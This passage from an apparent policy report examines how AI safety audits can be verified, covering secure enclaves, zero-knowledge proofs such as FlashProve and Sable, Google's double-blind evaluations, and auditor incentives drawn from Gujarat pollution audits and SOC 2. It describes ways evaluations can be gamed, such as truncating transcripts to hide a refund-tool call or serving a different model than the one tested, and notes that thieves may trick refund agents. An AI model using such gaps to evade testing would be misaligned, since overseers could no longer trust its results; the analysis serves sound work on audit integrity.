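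Their design also lets a developer test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was made from the full one. A buyer still has to assume that the two behave alike. The gap in the knowledge scores is a reason for caution, although the two copies also differed in how much text they could take in.

Everyone involved has to trust the maker of the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Running the test on several makers' hardware would let readers choose whose signature to trust. But it would also give thieves more chances to steal the model or the prompts, because they would need to break only one enclave.

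Physical attacks are a further problem. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop attackers with physical access to the machine. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes protection against sophisticated physical attacks as typically limited. According to noze, NVIDIA does not intend its H100 enclaves to withstand such attacks.

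### Google's double-blind tests

Later enclaves can use GPUs, which makes it possible to test commercial models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested one of Google's Gemini models in such an enclave. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the hardware as an NVIDIA H100 enclave on Google's cloud.

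OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software that coordinated two tests of a Google model. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and that Google could not see their prompts or the model's responses.

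Google mainly wanted to keep the test questions away from developers, who might otherwise train a later model on them. Secrecy also helps with hostile tests, since sellers can block attacks they have seen. But Google owned both the model and the machines, so the company whose model was being tested had physical access to the hardware. Although the enclave is supposed to keep the machines' owner out, its protection is weakest against physical access. A more sceptical evaluator could insist on using someone else's data centre, though the model's owner might reasonably object to sending its weights there.

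Flash-Lite is also one of Google's small models. The workshop summary says that current enclaves are generally unsuitable for large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The model's owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, runs the model and produces a file proving that the committed weights gave a particular answer to a particular prompt. Anyone can check the file without seeing the weights.

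It may seem impossible to check a calculation without repeating it, but there is a simple example. Language models spend much of their time multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion small multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether:

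A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only about 50 million. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime near two billion, and r is drawn from the same range, a wrong C will pass at most about one time in two billion.

Proofs about language models use more elaborate random checks, because the checker doesn't have the weights. The prover commits to the weights and the intermediate results, then answers random questions about them. A hash of the commitments normally determines the questions, so the prover can't choose easy ones. To keep the weights secret, the prover also mixes in random numbers that hide the real values while still letting the checks work.

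In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues applied such proofs to whole evaluations. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that can be checked without exchanging messages with the prover.) They proved a model's output on each item in a dataset and bundled the proofs into an attestation that a model with fixed, private weights had reached a stated accuracy or fairness score. The method works in principle for any standard neural network, but the computation needed to prove the outputs of large language models was then a serious obstacle. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024, and found that it took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion weights.

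The largest model with a published proof by late 2026 was Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the system behind it, FlashProve, which Anthropic built with academic and industry partners. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

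- One H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens a second.
- A proof for 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 MB, and a checker needs about 17 seconds to verify it.
- Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and then covers about 16 million requests.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

At that speed, one GPU could prove 5,000 attempts of 1,024 tokens each in about 13 hours. However, FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). That limit covers everything the model reads, and the refund agent's system prompt and list of tools might fill it, leaving no room for the customer's messages.

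*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system that handles up to 16,384 tokens but works with smaller models, of about 32 billion weights. Proving a 4,096-token request takes 41 to 50 times as long as running it and costs 6.4 cents. Proving 5,000 such requests would therefore cost about $320, probably a small part of the price of an audit. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one leaks a little information, and after about 20,000 of them a checker could work out the secret weights, so Solberg recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

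The two systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely next one. A looser option covers every token of a reply but not the random choices between tokens, and it still accepts a reply that someone cut short. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it stopped and the random choices, which it ties to a number the server didn't pick. This difference matters a lot for a safety test. If the refund agent wrote "I can't approve that" and then called the refund tool, a tester using FlashProve's looser option could hide the call by cutting the record after the first sentence.

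Both systems prove computations by an altered version of the model, which uses exact integers instead of the usual approximate arithmetic. On one text benchmark, the most likely next token in Sable's version of one model matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. Two other models lost less than two percentage points on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the changed tokens may often not matter. But an attack that fails against the integer version might work against the original. The proof applies directly to the model customers use only if the company also serves them the integer version.

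In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by proving replies from unmodified servers. Most of Song's full proofs are of small models, and one for a model with 0.6 billion weights took about 450 seconds of GPU time.

A bug in a proof system's code could also make the checking program accept a false proof. Anthropic's team used the proof checker Lean to verify FlashProve's protocol, but does not guarantee that the paper, the protocol's Lean version and the running code all match.

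### How the two methods compare

| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Model's weights | Hidden from the tester | Hidden with FlashProve; Sable leaks them gradually |
| Tester's prompts | Hidden from the model's owner | The owner sees them in order to make the proof |
| Extra cost | 48 times in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype; perhaps 5 with GPUs | About 41 to 94 times |
| Largest model | Not suited to the biggest models; Google has tested a small commercial one | About 400 billion weights, for short texts |
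| Whom to trust | The hardware's maker, and anyone who can touch the machine | Whoever checked the mathematics and the code |
| Checking it later | Depends on the maker's keys remaining secure | Anyone can check it at any time |

A tester with secret attacks would usually prefer an enclave, since a proof requires the model's owner to run those attacks and therefore see them. A buyer who distrusts the hardware's maker, or expects a dispute years later, would do better with a proof. They could also use both methods, with the tester running the secret attacks in an enclave and the seller later proving selected replies to customers.

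Both methods still allow a tester to report only the best of several runs. In an enclave, for example, every run produces a genuine signature. The commitment made beforehand should therefore state how many runs there will be, and the enclave should publish a record of every run it starts. Schnabl and colleagues leave out some details a real system would need, including how to prevent replays of old messages.

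### Weak attacks, changed agents and outside tools

Proof that a test was run does not establish that the test was good. If the tester used old public attacks or a grader that misses half the failures, the signed failure rate will be just as misleading as an unsigned one. An enclave could make such errors harder to find. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the audit program releases only one overall score, so nobody can read the transcripts and notice, for example, that the grader passed a conversation in which the agent paid a thief. If the model's owner agreed, the enclave could release encrypted transcripts to the tester.

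Secrecy also makes testing harder for skilled human attackers, who read each response before writing their next message. They need a live connection and have to log each attack as it happens, whereas a fixed list of prompts is easy to commit to and run in an enclave. An agreed plan can therefore set the rules of their test but not the exact prompts.

To show that customers get the tested agent, the seller has to attest the live service as well as the test. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the live model also runs in an enclave, which checks the model's hash against that of the tested model and signs every reply. This is stronger evidence than a statistical comparison of the two copies' answers, because even a small change in the weights changes the hash.

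Proving every reply at 70 times the normal cost would be far too expensive, but proving a sample might be enough. FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has answered, so the shop could pick 60 past replies at random each month and ask for proofs of them, provided the seller had kept the exact inputs. As with fabricated records, 60 checks would very probably catch a seller who had used a different model for 5% of replies.

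A model's hash leaves out much of what makes an agent safe or dangerous. If the attestation covers only the weights, the seller can rewrite the system prompt or remove the $500 cap without changing the hash. The seller should therefore also hash the prompt, the tool settings and the payment code. But then any change to these, even a corrected spelling mistake, will require a new attestation, so a seller who makes changes every week will need a new one every week.

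Test runs are harder to verify when the AI system uses outside tools. The refund agent asks the shop's database whether an order exists, and that database is outside the enclave. An attestation can show that the agent received the answer "order delivered" and then refused the refund, but not that the order had been delivered. The tester could put simulated tools inside the enclave and hash them too, but the test would then be of the simulation. Or the shop's servers could sign their answers, so that the log showed which server sent each one.

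A zero-knowledge proof of an agent's run would have to cover each of the model's replies and the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. FlashProve and Sable prove only that a model produced text from a prompt. No one seems to have published a proof that covers a complete agent calling outside tools.

Many sellers don't have the weights because they rent the model from a supplier. If the refund agent runs on Claude or GPT, only the supplier could load the model into an enclave or prove that a reply came from it. Anthropic has researched servers that attest to their own software before they receive customers' data, but described the work as an early sketch when publishing it in June 2025, according to noze.

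### Who uses these methods

As of late 2026, mostly researchers and a few large institutions use these methods, in trials. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the first attempt at a two-sided test, a 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute on an H100 enclave. They tested GPT-2, a public model then five years old, on part of a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect. Google's tests in 2026 were the first in which both sides had real secrets.

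In the United States, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to work on confidential evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The work is meant to inform voluntary standards, so AI developers are not required to use the results.

Others want to give auditors more than a score. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave hosting, reports that the think tank Pour Demain used its service to run a tool that examines a model's internal workings, while the system restricted what data could leave. This setup might let an auditor inspect a secret model without being able to copy it.

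Start-ups are trying to sell zero-knowledge proofs as well. One, Attestable, raised $20 million in August 2026 and reported proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. According to noze, the company had not at that time named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the measurement.

Brundage and colleagues argued in January 2026 that the two highest of their four levels of AI audit were not yet feasible, partly because auditors can't rule out deception by the company. They saw zero-knowledge proofs as a promising remedy but wanted them to require much less computation. FlashProve came out ten months later and partly solved this problem, though only for short texts.

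AIUC does not appear to use enclaves or zero-knowledge proofs for AIUC-1, and it could hardly require them yet because so many agents run on rented models. It could, however, require cryptographic commitments now. Before each quarterly test, AIUC could hash the plan, the grading program and the seller's configuration, and have an independent organisation timestamp the hashes. During the test, it could send that organisation a running hash of the log. This would require a small script and no help from the model's supplier.

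## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Signed logs make a test harder to fake, but an auditor can be lenient without faking anything. Suppose an audit firm finds that the refund agent has no daily limit on refunds. The seller needs its certificate by Friday to close the deal with the online shop, and it will choose an auditor again next year. The audit firm could call the gap minor, or accept a promise to add the limit later. It could defend either decision, and may sincerely believe the decision is right. But a firm that settles every doubt in the client's favour will probably keep more clients than one that doesn't.

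Skilled auditors face this pressure too. Bloomberg Government's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* (2025) describes an allegation that top partners at an audit firm campaigned to keep a bank as a client. The bank failed weeks after a clean audit. The factory auditors in Short and colleagues' study also reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit.

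### When cutting corners pays

A firm that cares only about money will do careful work if:

chance of being caught and punished × loss if punished > gain from cutting corners

Suppose an audit firm can save $40,000 by skipping interviews and reading two log files instead of the planned twenty. If losing its accreditation would cost it $2 million in future profit, skipping the work loses money on average when the chance of losing accreditation for it is above 2% (40,000 / 2,000,000).

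The chance of punishment depends on how often the scheme owner catches careless firms and how often it expels the ones it catches. A scheme owner that repeated one audit in five, and recognised half of the careless audits it repeated, would catch 10% of them. If it expelled only one in 20 of the firms it caught, the chance of punishment would be 0.5% and the expected loss $10,000, so cutting corners would leave a firm $30,000 better off. The scheme owner would have to expel at least one in five to reach the break-even chance of 2%.

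Scheme owners hesitate to expel firms, so a smaller penalty that they always apply can work better. If they fined a firm $500,000 for every careless audit they caught, the firm would expect to lose $50,000 on each careless audit, more than the $40,000 it saves.

Expulsion is also a weaker threat to a firm that rushes many audits, because the firm can lose its accreditation only once. If cutting corners saves $40,000 per audit and carries a 2% chance of expulsion, which would cost the firm $2 million, the firm breaks even on average on one careless audit. If it cuts corners on 15, it saves $600,000 and has a 26% chance of losing the $2 million, an expected loss of about $523,000, so it gains about $77,000 on average.

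The gain from leniency may also include the client's future business. If a strict report would drive away a client worth $160,000 in future profit, leniency is worth $200,000 in total, and the break-even chance rises from 2% to 10%. This part of the gain disappears if the client can't choose its auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator.

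Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had been hiring private firms to measure their emissions in three seasons each year. Auditors needed suitable degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports. But factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, while the measurements and visits for a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

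The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two regions. The researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
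4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also visited some of the factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare reports with independent measurements in both groups.

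Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of their readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), while only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

The new system cut these false readings by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories in the new system. Hiring better auditors therefore can't explain the improvement, because the same firms reported differently under different incentives.

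Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Water pollution fell most, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group made the difference larger, and capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

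The improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time for readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

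Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, but they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Which part did the work?

The researchers introduced the parts as a package, so the experiment can't give each one's separate effect. It does offer some clues.

The old system already required factories to change auditors after three years and threatened auditors with a ban, but these rules had not kept auditors honest. A factory could replace one lenient auditor with another.

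The bonuses probably helped. When they began, reported pollution at factories in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else might have changed at the same moment. Auditors in the new system were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before the bonuses began, so the other parts of the new system must have mattered too.

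The evidence for the back-checks is weaker. When the colleges began visiting factories under the old system, auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at those factories. They may have realised that they could now be checked there too.

Higher pay alone probably would not have worked, because auditors could have kept the extra money and changed nothing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform support one another. If auditors are not assigned at random, those known for leniency still win clients, even when somebody checks some of the work, and if the fee is too low, an honest auditor loses money on every job.

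The deterrence condition supports the same conclusion. Under random assignment, auditors could no longer gain a client's future business by misreporting, and the back-checks made them more likely to be caught. The bonus scheme made the penalty small but automatic. The least accurate auditors earned $350 less per audit than the most accurate, and nobody had to decide whether to expel them.

### From factories to AI agents

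AIUC could copy much of this because it decides whose audits count toward a certificate. It could assign an auditor to each seller, set the fee and pay a second team to repeat some of the work. Suppose it oversaw 100 audits a year and paid $30,000 each for partial repeats of 20 of them. Spread across all 100 audits, the $600,000 total would add $6,000 to the price of each.

Gujarat's measurement checks are harder to copy in AI audits. The auditor and the back-checker there used the same equipment at the same outlet, but two people who attack the refund agent may get different failure rates because one is more skilled. If AIUC paid bonuses for matching the second tester, two testers who both used an old list of public attacks would earn the top rate. It would be better to reward testers for finding planted flaws and cut the pay of those who miss failures that a second tester finds with the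 same methods.

Much of an AI audit also involves judgement. A back-checker can show that an auditor invented a reading, but it is harder to show that the auditor called a missing daily limit "minor" to favour the client.

A random draw could have few firms to choose from under AIUC-1, which has fewer than ten known audit firms, some of which may already do other work for a seller. Gujarat had 42 in the experiment's first year. A new firm also has to learn how the agent works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a client is costly.

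The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the effects might fade, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. Collusion seems at least as likely in AI, where the same few firms would probably do both the auditing and the back-checking.

### Rating agencies and cheap SOC 2 reports

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Critics blame this arrangement for the inflated ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support this criticism. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business. The other compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid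 agency seemed to have more business at stake.

In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement requiring borrowers to pay credit rating agencies upfront. This stops a borrower from withholding the fee after a bad rating, but the borrower can still choose another agency next time.

SOC 2 audits are a closer parallel to AIUC-1. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* reported accountants' warnings that a push for high-volume work might reduce quality and objectivity. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026) identified 261 firms that do SOC 2 audits, so a client that dislikes one firm's findings can try at least 260 others.

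A month later, an anonymous critic accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing for such audits, of faking the process. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, that more than 99% of its clients had gone through two audit firms in the previous six months, and that these firms approved whatever they received. Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* repeats the claim that 493 of 494 leaked reports were essentially the same document.

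Delve's founders deny the allegations, calling them a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). But one founder admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. The company said it would drop substandard audit firms and offer free repeat audits, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch reporting. Workplace Privacy Report, a legal blog, described the matter as still unfolding, so the central claims remain allegations.

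According to DeepDelver, Delve first quoted a client $15,000 for SOC 2. When the client threatened to go to a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certification (ISO 27001) and 200 hours of penetration testing. If that is accurate, the whole fee would have paid the testers only $30 an hour and left nothing for either audit. As in Gujarat, a price below the cost of the work is a warning sign that a buyer can notice without proving fraud. The shop could ask the refund agent's maker how many hours its auditors worked and what they charged.

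The AICPA, which oversees SOC 2, responded by tightening its peer reviews, in which accountants examine other firms' work. From June 2026, its staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of SOC 2 firms and contact the reviewers early, according to *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* in the Journal of Accountancy. Follow-up may include an outsider's review of completed audits. This may catch more careless firms, but clients still choose and pay their auditors.

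### The dispute over AIUC

Zack Korman, a security researcher, argues that AIUC has conflicts of interest at every step because its roles range from writing the standard to earning money from insurance. Zeltser reports this argument in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* and compares the arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies.

AIUC also helps sellers prepare. Co-founder Rajiv Dattani said on The Cognitive Revolution that the smallest client had two or three employees when work began. AIUC helped it add the required safeguards and fix the problems testing had found. A company that small probably needed the help. But if AIUC advises the refund agent's maker to add a filter and the next test shows the filter is useless, AIUC has to report that its own advice failed.

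An outside firm such as Schellman examines the evidence, which limits AIUC's control over the result. But this doesn't make AIUC's own tests independent, and the seller chooses the outside firm.

Sellers pay AIUC a yearly fee of five or six figures, depending on the product. AIUC has not published what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). If AIUC decides case by case, it could be lenient towards a client whose renewal is due.

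AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. Co-founder Rune Kvist argued that the rating agency Moody's had nothing at stake except trust, whereas AIUC loses money if the agents it insures cause large losses. He added that insurers would then refuse to work with AIUC and it would go out of business.

### Who pays when an insured agent fails?

AIUC's founders said they would set it up as a managing general agent, a company that designs and prices insurance while a licensed insurer issues the policies and pays the claims. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, cites media reports that AIUC operated this way as of mid-2026. Beazley is one insurer named as a partner. AIUC earns commission on the premiums and perhaps an additional commission that shrinks as claims rise.

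AIUC therefore loses income when an insured agent causes a large loss, but it doesn't pay the claim. Ordinary commission also rises with the number of policies sold, which gives AIUC a reason to certify more agents. The more its commission varies with claims, the more reason AIUC has to be strict, but it does not appear to have published how much of the commission does.

Suppose AIUC must either pass a doubtful agent or lose a renewal worth $100,000. Suppose also that a major claim would cost it $200,000 in commission, plus $3 million in future income if the insurer ended the partnership. AIUC would then expect to lose money by passing the agent only if doing so raised the chance of such a claim by more than about 3 percentage points (100,000 / 3,200,000). If it raised the chance by 5 points, the expected cost would be $160,000, more than the renewal is worth. If it raised the chance by only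 1 point, the expected cost would be $32,000, and AIUC would make more money by passing the agent, even if the rare disaster would be enormous.

The incentive therefore works best for harms that are common, quick to appear and covered by the policy. If thieves regularly tricked insured AI refund agents out of large sums, claims would arrive within months and AIUC would have good reason to tighten its tests.

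Other harms affect AIUC's income less:

- **Delayed harms.** A thief who takes small refunds may go unnoticed for 18 months. By then AIUC may have collected its commission and the seller may have changed insurers.
- **Harms that never become claims.** Dattani said that companies often just write off small AI losses, so insurers don't see them. An honest customer wrongly refused a $60 refund is even less likely to appear in the data.
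- **Harms above the policy's limit.** An insurer with a $5 million limit pays the same for a $5 million loss as for a $500 million one.
- **Agents without insurance.** Mindgard describes the insurance as a separate product that a company may buy after certification. If the seller doesn't buy it, a disaster may damage AIUC's reputation but costs it no commission.

Kvist's favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on many electrical products. Insurers funded it around 1900 because they were paying for houses that burned down. It is a good precedent for letting insurers shape safety standards but a weaker defence of AIUC, because AIUC collects fees from the companies it certifies while another company pays the claims.

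### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Leniency no longer attracts clients | Few qualified firms; whoever runs the draw may have an interest in the result |
| Pooled fees | The client can't bargain down or withhold the fee | The client can still pick a lenient firm |
| Mandatory rotation | Auditors can't grow too close to a client | The client picks the next firm, which has to learn about the agent |
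| Ban on advising audit clients | Nobody has to judge their own advice | The auditor still wants to keep the client |
| Mandatory insurance | Someone with money at risk has a reason to check | Little effect on delayed, unclaimed or very large harms |

Assigning auditors at random addresses the problem most directly. In Gujarat, researchers with no stake in the factories' results made the assignments. If AIUC chose the auditor for each seller, audit firms would depend on AIUC for work instead of on the sellers, and AIUC earns more when more agents pass. An outside body should therefore make the random assignments.

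Pooled fees work well alongside random assignment. Sellers could pay a fixed price into a fund, which would pay the audit firm the same amount whatever the result. The price has to cover a proper audit, or audit firms will save money by doing less work.

Rotation is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, as Gujarat's three-year limit showed. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the American securities regulator supported it for company auditors, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Rotation might still help a little if the client couldn't choose the replacement. In Short and colleagues' study, teams with a returning auditor reported slightly fewer violations, although factories may also have improved between visits.

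A ban on advising would be relatively easy for AIUC to adopt. AIUC could explain what the standard requires, and other companies could help sellers design the fixes. Sarbanes-Oxley restricts the services that auditors can sell to companies they audit. Such a ban removes only one conflict, because a firm that gives no advice still wants to be hired again the next year.

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that governments should require developers of the most advanced AI to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would stake their own capital on assessments of risk. This would be a stronger incentive than commission, because an insurer that accepted a poor audit would pay for the consequences. But insurers compete for customers and might accept a weak audit to win one. They would also have little reason to prevent damage beyond a policy's limit, which matters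 far more for an AI system that could help someone make a biological weapon than for one that issues refunds.

The most promising combination for AIUC-1 is close to the one used in Gujarat. An outside body would assign auditors for two or three years, a common fund would pay them, and a second team would repeat one audit in five without warning. Auditors' pay would fall automatically for poor work, so AIUC wouldn't have to choose between expelling a firm and doing nothing. The outside body would also have to repeat some of AIUC's own tests, because changing how sellers get their auditors doesn't reduce AIUC's interest in the results.

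Companies that sell AI systems might resist having an auditor assigned to them. If the scheme is voluntary, they can buy a different certificate, and many buyers won't know the difference. The scheme could therefore lose clients by becoming stricter, unless large buyers or insurers insisted on its certificate.

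## Government licensing and inspection of AI auditors

A government can stop companies from switching to a softer scheme by making audits compulsory and deciding who may carry them out. Most of the rules so far do more of the first than the second. This table starts with the regime that checks auditors least:

| Regime | Who gets audited | What the state checks about the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies that volunteered | Nothing |
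| Illinois | Large developers of the most advanced models, from 2028 | Nothing in advance, though the law sets criteria |
| Connecticut | Participants in a pilot, from July 2027 | The state approves up to five IVOs |
| European Union | Makers of some high-risk AI systems | National authorities designate auditors and monitor them |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed, July 2026) | The very largest American developers | A federal official licenses IVOs, can order repeat assessments and must revoke licences on set grounds |
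| PCAOB (financial audits) | Companies listed in the United States | Inspectors re-examine finished audits |

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers or products. Most of these regimes probably wouldn't cover the maker of the refund agent, but they might cover the company that supplies its underlying model.

### Audits without a check on the auditor

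The accord that the White House released in September 2026 is the loosest arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). It also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with almost anyone.

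Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed an act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the company has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work.

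The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of these models, and must not have a financial interest in the developer. However, nobody appears to accredit the auditors. The developer picks a firm and decides whether it is competent, and the state can object only afterwards. The act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which hardly exist yet for this kind of work.

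The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit done, and the state could presumably argue that an audit by an unqualified firm doesn't count. But it would need evidence, and developers need only send the state a redacted copy of the report. That copy may not show whether the auditor spent a month attacking the model or a day reading its documentation.

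### Approval in Connecticut and designation in Europe

Connecticut's pilot will add a check before the audit by having the state approve the IVOs. A limit of five should let a small state office review each applicant carefully. But the limit also leaves clients with little choice, and the state may hesitate to remove an IVO when only four others remain. Approval at entry has the same weakness as a witness audit, because the firm knows it is being judged.

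For decades, the European Union's product laws have relied on "notified bodies", private organisations that national authorities designate to assess products such as medical devices. The EU's AI Act extends this system to AI. An applicant must show its national authority that it is independent of the companies it assesses, has enough competent staff and can protect confidential information. If it already has an accreditation certificate, it submits that as evidence. The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant has a certificate and two months if it doesn't.

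The national authority continues to monitor the body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The Commission can also investigate a body whose competence is in doubt. A certificate from one member state is valid in all of them, so the Commission's power to investigate gives other countries some protection against an authority that is too friendly to its local firms.

For most of the high-risk uses that the act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the maker assesses its own system. Notified bodies are involved mainly with some biometric systems and with products that already needed one, such as medical devices that contain AI. A refund agent would not need a notified body.

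The rules on designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but the duties that create work for them come later. The act originally set start dates for these duties of August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, postpones them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### The breast implants that passed every audit

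Designation didn't prevent a major medical scandal in Europe. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, and the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. PIP had approval to use a medical-grade gel, but for years it filled many implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. About 300,000 women around the world received PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's implant factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance, so staff could hide the industrial silicone. According to the EU's Court of Justice, which considered the case in 2017, TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants themselves. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

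The auditors were checking whether PIP had sound procedures for making implants, and according to its paperwork, it did. Two simple checks might have exposed the fraud. A laboratory could have analysed the gel in an implant bought from a hospital, or an auditor could have compared the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it sold.

The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. EU law on medical devices now requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and to test samples of their products.

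An AI company could show auditors excellent procedures and then serve customers a cheaper model than the one tested. The AI Act allows a notified body to run its own tests and requires it to do so if the maker's tests don't satisfy it. But a company deceiving its auditor will make sure its tests look satisfactory. The company would find it harder to hide the switch from an unannounced check of the live service.

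### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, contains the most detailed licensing scheme for AI auditors in the United States. It would create two kinds of audit.

Developers that earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework. The auditor would need demonstrated competence but not a licence. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result of the audit.

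Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough, which is much harder than checking whether the company follows it. A company could follow its framework perfectly and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons, if the framework allowed it.

To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official. The plan would have to set out:

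- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods that the applicant would use
- how it would prescribe fixes for any problems and check that the developer made them
- how it would keep its methods up to date
- which subcontractors it would use
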